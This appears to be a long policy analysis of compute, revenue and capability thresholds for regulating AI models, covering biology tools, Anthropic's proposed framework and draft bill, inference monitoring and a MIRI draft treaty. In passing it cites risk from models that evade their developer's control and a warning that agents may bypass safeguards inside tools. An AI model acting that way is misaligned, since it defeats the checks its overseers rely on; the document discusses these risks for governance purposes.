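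Safeguards are rare on specialised biology models. Epoch AI searched about 34,000 papers, used language models to find and describe relevant biology models, and checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. It found documented safeguards for 95 percent of frontier language models but only 1.4 percent of the other models. Only 2.5 percent of all the models had a documented risk assessment. Another survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards on 3 percent of 375 biology tools.

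Many of these models probably have little potential for misuse, even without safeguards. Where a model does have safeguards, they may not work. Epoch did not test any, and notes that if a developer removes dangerous data before training but releases the model's parameters, others may be able to restore the missing ability through fine-tuning.

### Testing agents with real tools

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on seven language models, some closed and some open-weight. In the first part, the agents had to name a suitable tool for a task. Many scored around 80 percent when the question described what the tool should do, but many scores fell to between 30 and 70 percent when the agents had to work out the right tool from a realistic research scenario.

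In the second part, the agents had to operate two published tools. They generally navigated the software and followed a sensible plan, but most could not complete the tasks every time. A single mistake in handling data often ruined an otherwise reasonable attempt. Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help, so even an expert user might not know what to tell them.

The closed models often refused to answer, especially when a question involved potential risk, but a user could turn to an open-weight model instead. This resembles pairing a restricted model with an unrestricted one, except that here the unrestricted model contributes specialist knowledge.

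The test was easier than real use because the researchers had already downloaded the tools and installed most of what they needed. It was harder because each agent received one instruction and no further help, whereas a person watching could have corrected many of the small mistakes. The researchers also made no attempt to get around refusals.

The study measured whether agents could run the tools. Nobody tested the resulting designs in a laboratory to see whether they would work, and the study did not compare agents with human users. It is good evidence that agents can make the computing work easier, but it does not establish how much closer they would bring a user to having a weapon.

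### The laboratory barrier

A design on a computer does no harm until someone makes it, and AI-generated designs often fail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal experience to use either the internet only or the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

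| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the main series of tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The difference was not statistically significant, and with only nine successes the trial could not measure a small effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than double the success rate.

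Participants with language models did get further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the models often answered the more technical questions incorrectly.

The trial is strong evidence that models with good scores on biology tests did not give beginners a large practical advantage in mid-2025. Later models may help more. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone with harmful intentions might lack, but they also worked without a teacher or a team.

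This trial provides little evidence about specialised tools, because it tested language models and gave participants a known procedure to reproduce, not something new to design. The people who gain most from an agent that runs biology tools may be trained biologists who cannot program, rather than beginners, because they already have the practical skills that the participants lacked. Neither this trial nor the RAND study tested such people.

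Other evidence is mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study by Anthropic in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies found little or no effect. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard University, considers physical obstacles still important but weakening.

### Rules for the field instead of a general threshold

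Lawmakers could restore a separate compute threshold for biology. Even a threshold that covered only the largest models could affect smaller ones, because developers build many smaller models on a few large ones. In Epoch's database, 58 models started from a single family. A rule that required the original developer to assess the risks before release would affect all later models in such a family.

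Such a threshold would still miss small models trained from scratch on dangerous data. California's yearly review is also poorly suited to setting one, because the statute calls for the updated definition to fit foundation models at the frontier. A capability threshold, which selects models by test results, would suit the field better in principle but would require tests that many university groups have never run.

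Data controls target the input that seems to limit these models most. Governments or database owners could restrict access to the small part of biological data that is most useful for causing harm, and leave the rest open. This would work best for new data, because copies of existing public data are already circulating. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* treats filtering training data as weak protection on its own against capable coding agents, but includes it as one layer of a broader defence.

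Developers could also limit who uses the most dangerous tools. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes that developers assign each tool a risk level, offer different levels of access and check that users have a legitimate reason to use it. These limits would not affect open tools that have already been released. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that agents may bypass safeguards inside a tool, or help users reproduce a restricted tool from published research. It therefore wants developers to monitor what their agents do with tools, as well as what users type.

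DNA synthesis screening takes effect when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and can refuse suspicious ones. They do not need to know which models the customer used, how much compute went into them or whether the customer combined them, so screening is better suited to combined models than any rule about single models.

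An open letter in June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software could detect some AI-altered sequences in recent tests, but companies will have to keep updating it as design tools improve. Screening also depends on every supplier taking part, and it does not address cyberattacks or most chemical weapons. It could therefore replace a compute threshold for only part of the harm that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

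## The proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers

California and New York apply their rules for frontier models to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic wants a federal law that starts at 10^25, but only for companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. This law would cover efficient frontier models like those McCandlish described in December, but exempt start-ups whose models used the same amount of compute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that it would cover the start-ups too.

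### How the conditions combine

Anthropic (2026) published the proposal in June as its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer has duties only if it meets both of two criteria, and the second offers a choice:

- It develops models that need more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The revenue figure would rise with inflation. It would count only AI revenue, whereas SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue. The spending test would also cover well-funded companies that have not yet sold much.

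In practice, the money tests would mostly determine which developers the proposal covers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing to train a model with 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, which is 0.7 percent of a $1 billion research budget. Any company with that budget could afford such a model, so the compute test would mainly exclude rich companies that build only smaller models.

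Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each major release, and a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would review their assessment, and a government agency would review the coverage criteria every year. Anthropic also suggests adding a capability threshold later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

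### The draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, the scale of harm set in California's law (Mother Jones, *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

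Who would have to comply is less certain. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), attributes the revenue and spending tests to the June framework and does not say whether the bill repeats them. It probably does, because Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language. The blogger thezvi quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

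The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could reduce the duties of some small developers. For example, California now requires a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents. The start-up would meet neither of the framework's financial tests, so if the federal law displaced California's rules for every developer, the start-up would have neither the state nor the federal duties. Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the language on state law.

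In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI calls Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. One weakness he names is that the draft gives officials almost no power to make rules, while the FRONTIER Act gives them strong powers. If Congress wrote 10^25 into law without such powers, it would probably have to pass another law to change the number, as California's legislature must.

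### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI's count, which ends in mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more. Epoch could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Many of the estimates are rough. Epoch inferred some from test scores, using a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models whose compute is known.

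The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The other 14 include Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25 FLOP), both from much smaller companies.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast later totals by projecting the industry's computing power and the share that would go to training. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

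| Training compute | Models by the end of 2026 | Models by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Over 10^27 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. Both also assume that training runs will keep growing much as they did before 2025, an assumption that Anthropic's disclosure puts in doubt.

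Based on these medians, moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models above it at the end of 2026. The number of companies with duties would grow by less, because one company often makes several models and some companies would not meet the financial tests. None of these sources forecasts the number of companies.

### Sacks's objections

Sacks responded to the draft on 17 October with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", which 24/7 Wall St. reproduces in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

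David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He added that the rules would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers, and that richer companies could absorb them more easily.

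The figure of 10^27 is plausible for the largest training runs. Grok-3 had already used about half that much in early 2025, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that two models will exceed 10^27 by the end of 2026. But the largest models are not always the most capable. If McCandlish is right, some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a tenth of 10^27, so a threshold near that figure would miss them.

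The same problem would affect a threshold that moved with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule for all models within a factor of ten of the largest would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Such a rule would answer Sacks's complaint that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. But with the largest run at 10^27 operations, the threshold would again be 10^26, and a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would still be exempt.

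His claim about Silicon Valley is harder to reconcile with the framework. Most software companies use models that other companies trained, and a start-up that trains a large model has no duties until it passes one of the two money tests. These tests already come close to the limit he asked for, because they select companies by size.

The rules could still spread to companies that fine-tune other developers' models, because the framework does not specify whether a company that downloads and fine-tunes a model "develops" it. Suppose a software company earns $600 million a year from AI products built on a fine-tuned copy of Kimi K3, which probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. If the original training counts, the company has the same duties as OpenAI. The European Commission dealt with this problem through its one-third rule, and a US bill would need something similar.

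Sacks is right that fixed costs favour the largest companies, even among those above the money tests. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.03 percent for one with $30 billion. Start-ups below the tests would pay nothing directly, which would give them a small advantage over both companies. They might bear some cost indirectly, since Baker Botts expects the duties to influence the contracts of companies that buy AI from the large developers.

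Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August Sacks called an earlier idea for a federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. The comparison does not suit the October draft, which lets a model go on sale unless a judge stops it. It fits Amodei's November principles better, because they include mandatory testing and a government power to block both a model's release and its use inside the company, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

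### What happens as companies grow

A start-up that earns $50 million a year from AI would pass $500 million in 3.3 years if its revenue doubled annually, and in 2.1 years if it tripled. Some AI companies have grown faster. Hyunsoo Rim reported for Sherwood News that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion a few months later.

Spending can grow just as quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At Epoch's estimated growth rate of fourfold a year, spending of $433 million would pass $1 billion in about seven months. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending, but they show that a successful developer might stay below the limit only briefly.

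Sacks's objection is therefore strongest as a claim about what would happen "eventually." The revenue threshold would rise with prices, but AI revenues have been rising much faster. Training a model at 10^25 operations will also keep getting cheaper. If Congress never changed the numbers, the law would cover more companies every year, and many of them would be far behind the frontier. The yearly review could prevent this if somebody had the power to act on its findings.

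A company that passes $500 million in AI revenue is no longer the kind of firm the exemption is meant to protect. It can afford evaluators, and a failure in its products could affect many customers. The change would be abrupt, though, because the framework has no lighter duties for companies below the threshold. A company near $500 million would have a reason to delay revenue or split in two. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue to prevent splitting, but the framework does not mention affiliates.

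### Rules for companies instead of models

The money tests draw on an older argument for regulating companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law should identify developers by a feature of the company, such as its research spending, and then cover all of the company's risky activities. Their sample wording has no compute threshold and applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

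They compare AI developers with banks. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by changing how it operates, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing their models, the software around them and the safeguards.

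Small models are central to Ball and Ramakrishnan's case. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, although it was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI thinks it probably took fewer than 10^25. If so, Anthropic's lower threshold would not cover it as an individual model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why hundreds of such models working in parallel should be considered less dangerous than one large model just because each took less training.

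They also describe a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. The danger comes from using them together, so a developer required to assess only the stronger model could miss it. A duty on the company could require it to examine the pair, including when both models run only on its own computers.

Company-level rules would also avoid much of the dispute over what to count. Regulators would not have to decide whether compute used for synthetic data or a failed training run counts toward a model's total, or when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered developer could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models and systems. Between those reports, it would also report major decisions, whether about new training or new ways of connecting existing models.

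The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) disagrees about how to select the developers. In comments to California's expert group, it preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. It argued that a threshold should be measurable, verifiable and related to risk, and that compute best meets these criteria. Research spending is less closely related to risk, since a company can spend $1 billion on research that achieves little. But spending is easier to verify, because auditors routinely check company accounts and few outsiders can check a training run.

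Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches in a way that weakens the protection against small models used together. The developer's six-monthly risk report must cover every model offered to outsiders, whatever its size, and models used only inside the company if they are "substantially riskier". But the framework defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a "covered model", without specifying exactly which models are covered. Read narrowly, the term includes only models above 10^25, so harm from a group of smaller models would fall outside the definition. Replacing "model" with "model or system" would remove most of the doubt.

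### Three actors

The table applies four rules to a large laboratory, a start-up and an individual. The laboratory spends $3 billion a year on AI research and runs many copies of its own 30-billion-parameter models together. Each of these models was trained with 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The laboratory appears twice because the result depends on what else it has trained. The start-up has one model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, earns $50 million a year and spends $200 million on research. The individual combines downloaded models and trains nothing. For the EU, the table assumes that the two companies sell their models there and that the Commission has not designated any smaller model.

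| Actor | EU top-level duties | SB 53 frontier duties | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that also has a model at 5 × 10^25 | For the larger model only | None | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no model above 10^25 | None | None | Exempt | Covered |
| Start-up | Yes | None | Exempt | Exempt |
| Individual | None | None | Exempt | Exempt |

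The laboratory's larger model brings the whole company into Anthropic's framework, so its smaller models get at least some scrutiny. Without that model, the laboratory would be exempt despite spending three times the limit on research, because the framework covers only developers that meet both criteria. A rich company could therefore stay exempt by keeping every model just under 10^25, and still combine any number of them. Those models would not have to be weak, since GLM-5.2, which got a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack, is probably below that line. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose making the spending test sufficient on its own, which would close this gap.

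The pattern is reversed for the start-up, because only the EU would require it to look for dangerous capabilities. Its compute is close to Epoch's estimate for Mistral Large 2, so the case is realistic. If the start-up tripled its revenue every year, Anthropic's framework would begin to apply after about two years, even if the model had not changed. The delay is more serious if the start-up publishes the model's parameters, because it could not recall the copies once the framework applied. Giving a model away may also earn little or nothing, so the revenue test is least likely to cover the developers whose models are easiest to copy and combine.

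No change to the thresholds would cover a person who downloads models, because that person has no training compute, revenue or research budget to count. The law can apply only to the developers that released the models, and only if they were covered at the time of release. Supervising the leading companies also provides little delay before similar capabilities become openly available. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

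Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for large developers would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they have no "very good answer" for the rest of the problem. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Anthropic also expects cyber capabilities to spread well beyond the "handful of developers" it wants to regulate, and devotes the second half of its framework to measures that do not depend on who made the model, such as DNA synthesis screening, faster software repairs and stockpiles of protective equipment.

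## Thresholds based on capability, total compute or the whole system

Training thresholds and revenue tests don't cover someone who only downloads models, whatever level lawmakers choose. Other proposals would count the computing used to run models, test what the models can do, or control the chips and materials that a user needs.

One example for comparing these thresholds is a person who downloads twenty different open-weight models and runs them together on ten rented H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. Each model has 30 billion parameters and took 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train. Orchestration software divides the work among the models, which can search the web and run programs. At one byte per parameter, they take up 600 of the chips' 800 gigabytes of memory. In a month the models together process 20 billion tokens, enough for 200 attempts at AISI's 32-step simulated attack at the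 full budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

Nobody has shown that such a group could cause frontier-scale harm. The question is whether each rule would lead to the group being detected or limited if it could. The twenty models' combined training compute is 5.4 × 10^25 operations, about five times the EU threshold, but no law uses this total.

### Counting inference compute

A law could impose duties on anyone who uses more than a set amount of compute to run models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a version of this for an international agreement. Whoever has custody of the hardware would report its computing to national and international agencies, and anyone training or running AI above a threshold would have to meet common standards.

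Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) examines whether such measurement is feasible by rating twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already has in production. For example, all four companies count the tokens in each request because they charge for them. None reports the energy used by each request, and cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer needs perhaps five to ten more years of research. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, but a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

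Tokens are easier to count than the operations used to process them, because the number of operations depends on the model's size, which many companies do not publish. Providers also store and reuse earlier calculations, so a token they charge for may need little new computing. One chip may serve several customers at once, which makes it hard to divide its energy use or running time among them.

It is also hard to tell which tokens belong to the same task. A user can spread one task over several accounts or providers, and a company may use a single account to send requests from thousands of customers.

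Another problem is that a model's inference compute, unlike its training compute, is unknown before release, because it depends on how many people use the model and how long they let it work. A threshold on total inference compute would therefore mostly measure the model's popularity. A threshold for each user would avoid that, but the duties would begin only after the user had done much of the computing.

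At two operations per parameter, the twenty models use 6 × 10^10 operations per token, or 1.2 × 10^21 in the month, about one eight-thousandth of the EU's training threshold. A customer-service chatbot built on one of these models, with a million users who each exchange 2,000 tokens a day, would use 3.6 × 10^21 operations in the same month. An inference limit low enough to cover the twenty models would therefore also cover the chatbot.

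Ansari's ratings apply to companies that serve models commercially, but the user in the example rents chips instead. The cloud company can see that the user rented 7,200 chip-hours, but it does not ordinarily count the tokens. The user could report the token count, though someone planning an attack would not do so.

Reporting would cost little for a small firm that buys answers from a large provider, because the provider already keeps the records. A university that runs its own models would have to set up the record-keeping itself. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training runs does.

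### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. Ansari notes in an earlier paper on hardware that the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months. The same paper reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it periodically. The AI Act allows such changes but contains no formula for making them.

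A relative threshold would rise as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run doubled every six months, a threshold of 10^26 operations under this rule would reach 4 × 10^26 a year later. This design would burden small firms and open research the least, because it confines the duties to the few companies that train at that scale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that those companies do so only once or twice a year.

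The regulator would need a reliable figure for the largest run, which developers usually keep secret. If one company trained a model with four times the compute of the previous largest run, the threshold would quadruple, and some competitors' models would become exempt without having become any safer. The twenty models would fall further below the threshold every year.

The threshold could instead be based on performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would include a leading model that needed unusually little compute, as McCandlish says many of Anthropic's did. But the number of systems covered would depend on the pace of progress. If the best scores did not improve for a year, only systems that matched them would count, while many more would count after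 a year of rapid progress.

Neither version keeps the level of danger constant. To do that, a compute threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability drops threefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 would need to fall to 2.7 × 10^24 after about 14 months. It would then cover new models like the twenty, along with many harmless ones.

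In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Newsom's expert group warned that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates and advised lawmakers not to use them alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to recalibrate compute thresholds over time.

### Capability thresholds and cheap screening

A law could also base its threshold directly on test results, which could allow it to cover a dangerous small model and exempt a harmless large one. Some developers already use capability thresholds voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the examples of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose safety frameworks require stronger security and controls once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities.

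A capability threshold is circular because a developer has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Requiring every developer to run the full tests would remove most of the benefit of an exemption for small developers. If developers instead test only when they suspect danger, careless developers will do the least testing.

One solution is for every developer to run a short, cheap screening test, with only high-scoring models going on to the full assessment. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous. The screening test costs $1,000 per model, flags nine of the ten dangerous models, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. A full assessment costs $200,000 per model.

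| | Full assessments | Total cost | Dangerous models missed before full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess every model fully | 1,000 | $200 million | 0 |
| Screen first | About 59 | About $12.8 million | 1 |

These figures are invented, but the saving would be large whenever dangerous models are rare and the screen is much cheaper than the assessment.

Running a screen can be cheap. At AISI's price of $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2, ten attempts at the simulated attack would cost $460. Building the tests is harder because, as Puri points out, it takes considerable expertise and benchmarks quickly become outdated. If a public institute built the screen and ran it for free, small firms and open-source projects would face little burden beyond the delay.

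Developers also screen their own models. A framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reserves comprehensive testing for "notably capable" models. One sign that a model qualifies is that it has accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. With this rule, a developer doesn't have to repeat the full tests after every small update, but the rule works only if the developer has tested an earlier model properly.

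*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous in one area even though it scores poorly on general benchmarks. A threshold based on those benchmarks can therefore miss it. Tests for particular dangers would catch more of these systems, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that such tests can't detect a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

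Each of the twenty models could pass the screen alone, and the group would then go untested. Capability thresholds also give little guidance on who may obtain a capability once a model is released. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes using the same evaluations to assign levels of access. A company can enforce these levels on its own service, but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

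### Designation by an agency

In the United States, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It directs several departments to develop a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models qualify. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, among others.

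The order sets no compute threshold, so it could cover a small model with exceptional hacking ability. It does not cover biological or chemical dangers, and participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

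Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks saying that the process is meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". On that reading, each of the twenty models would qualify only if it were a large advance by itself.

Outsiders cannot check how the director applies the standard. In August, an official confirmed that the framework was complete but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

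The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, provide independent assessment, while government agencies keep the final decision.

De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government could keep its tests secret and still publish a compute or capability screen that tells developers when to expect a review. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption key length, for example. Publishing the screen would also help small firms, which are less likely than large ones to have contacts in Washington who can explain an unpublished rule.

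Designation is most useful when an agency learns something a formula would not capture, such as evidence that criminals have adopted a particular model. The European Commission has a similar power, with published criteria and binding duties. But either authority has to find the model in time, because designating one of the twenty after its release would not remove the user's copy. Neither authority designates models as a group.

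### Testing a model with its likely tools and partners

Evaluators could test each model together with the software and other models that users will probably add. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly supports this by including whole systems in its definition of frontier AI. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also leaves a safety margin for later improvements and the chance that someone steals and modifies the model, though the developer concedes that "estimating these future effects is very difficult".

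Testing a model in combination with other models and tools is a way of assessing it, so the law would still need another rule to decide which developers must run the tests. There are also too many combinations to test them all. Twenty models form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more, even without tools. Evaluators would have to choose a standard set, perhaps a popular scaffold, several copies of the model and a few strong open-weight partners.

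Brown and colleagues measure the gain from adding one model, which works when a strong model is paired with a weak one but can fail for a large group. If each of the twenty models has an independent 5 percent chance of completing a harmful task, and a verifier recognises success, the group has about a 64 percent chance of completing it, but adding the twentieth model raises that chance by only about 2 percentage points.

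With all twenty: 1 − 0.95^20 = 64.2 percent

With nineteen: 1 − 0.95^19 = 62.3 percent

Each developer could truthfully report that its model adds less than two percentage points to the group's success rate, even though the group succeeds almost two-thirds of the time. Real models share errors, so the group would probably succeed less often, but removing one member would often make even less difference. Regulators would therefore need to know the whole group's success rate as well as each model's contribution.

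They would then have to decide who is responsible. Requiring the developer of the twentieth model to withhold it would barely reduce the danger, and would punish whoever released last. A public institute could test popular groups of models at its own expense, which would suit small developers better than requiring each one to buy computing time and test other people's models. The results could warn defenders, even if no single developer could remove the danger.

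### Very low training limits and monitored chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, proposes much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
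|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Running existing models | Permitted |
| Keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100s in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they perform roughly 10^22 operations a week, so they would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. The limit on chips therefore supports the limit on training, because a group of chips small enough to go unmonitored cannot quickly do a large amount of training.

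The proposed treaty is mainly meant to stop anyone from creating AI far more capable than people, not to prevent misuse of small models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Each of the twenty models took 2.7 times the permitted training compute, so the treaty would have prevented their development if it had already been in force. If it took effect after developers had trained the models, it would let the user run all twenty. The user could also buy the ten chips and keep them at home, because ten is below the limit for monitoring.

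In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how limits of this kind could stop working. Barnett is also at MIRI and supports the limits. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor far smaller groups of chips. They also could not verify that a developer had deleted every copy, since the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

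Training limits can weaken in several ways even before that happens:

- Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small groups of chips, each below the limit.
- Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, by estimates of 3 to 60 times a year.
- Extra inference may make a permitted model dangerous.
- Researchers may keep publishing or secretly developing better methods after governments restrict such work.

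A capability that now takes 10^26 operations would need fewer than 10^24 after 4.2 years at the slow end of the range for algorithmic progress, and after 1.1 years at the fast end. If a dangerous model came to need only 10^23 operations, sixteen unmonitored H100s could train it in about ten weeks.

The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on more capable general-purpose AI. Inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing fails if algorithms keep improving.

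This design would restrict open research more than any other. Even the 600-million-parameter model among the European Commission's examples, trained with 1.3 × 10^23 operations, would need approval. A small firm could use existing models and develop approved applications such as self-driving cars, but it could not train a competitor to today's leading models. Whether these restrictions are reasonable depends mostly on how likely one considers the extinction that MIRI fears. The risk of fraud or ordinary cyberattacks involving small models would not justify them.

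### Leaving small models exempt and preparing for their use

The opposite approach accepts that people will obtain capable small models. Its supporters can argue that rules for frontier developers help only for the months until open-weight models catch up, and that governments should use that time to repair software, restrict dangerous materials and prepare for attacks.

One option is to act through cloud companies. Ansari's hardware paper notes that they already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The software is also designed to detect training, whereas the user in the example only runs models.

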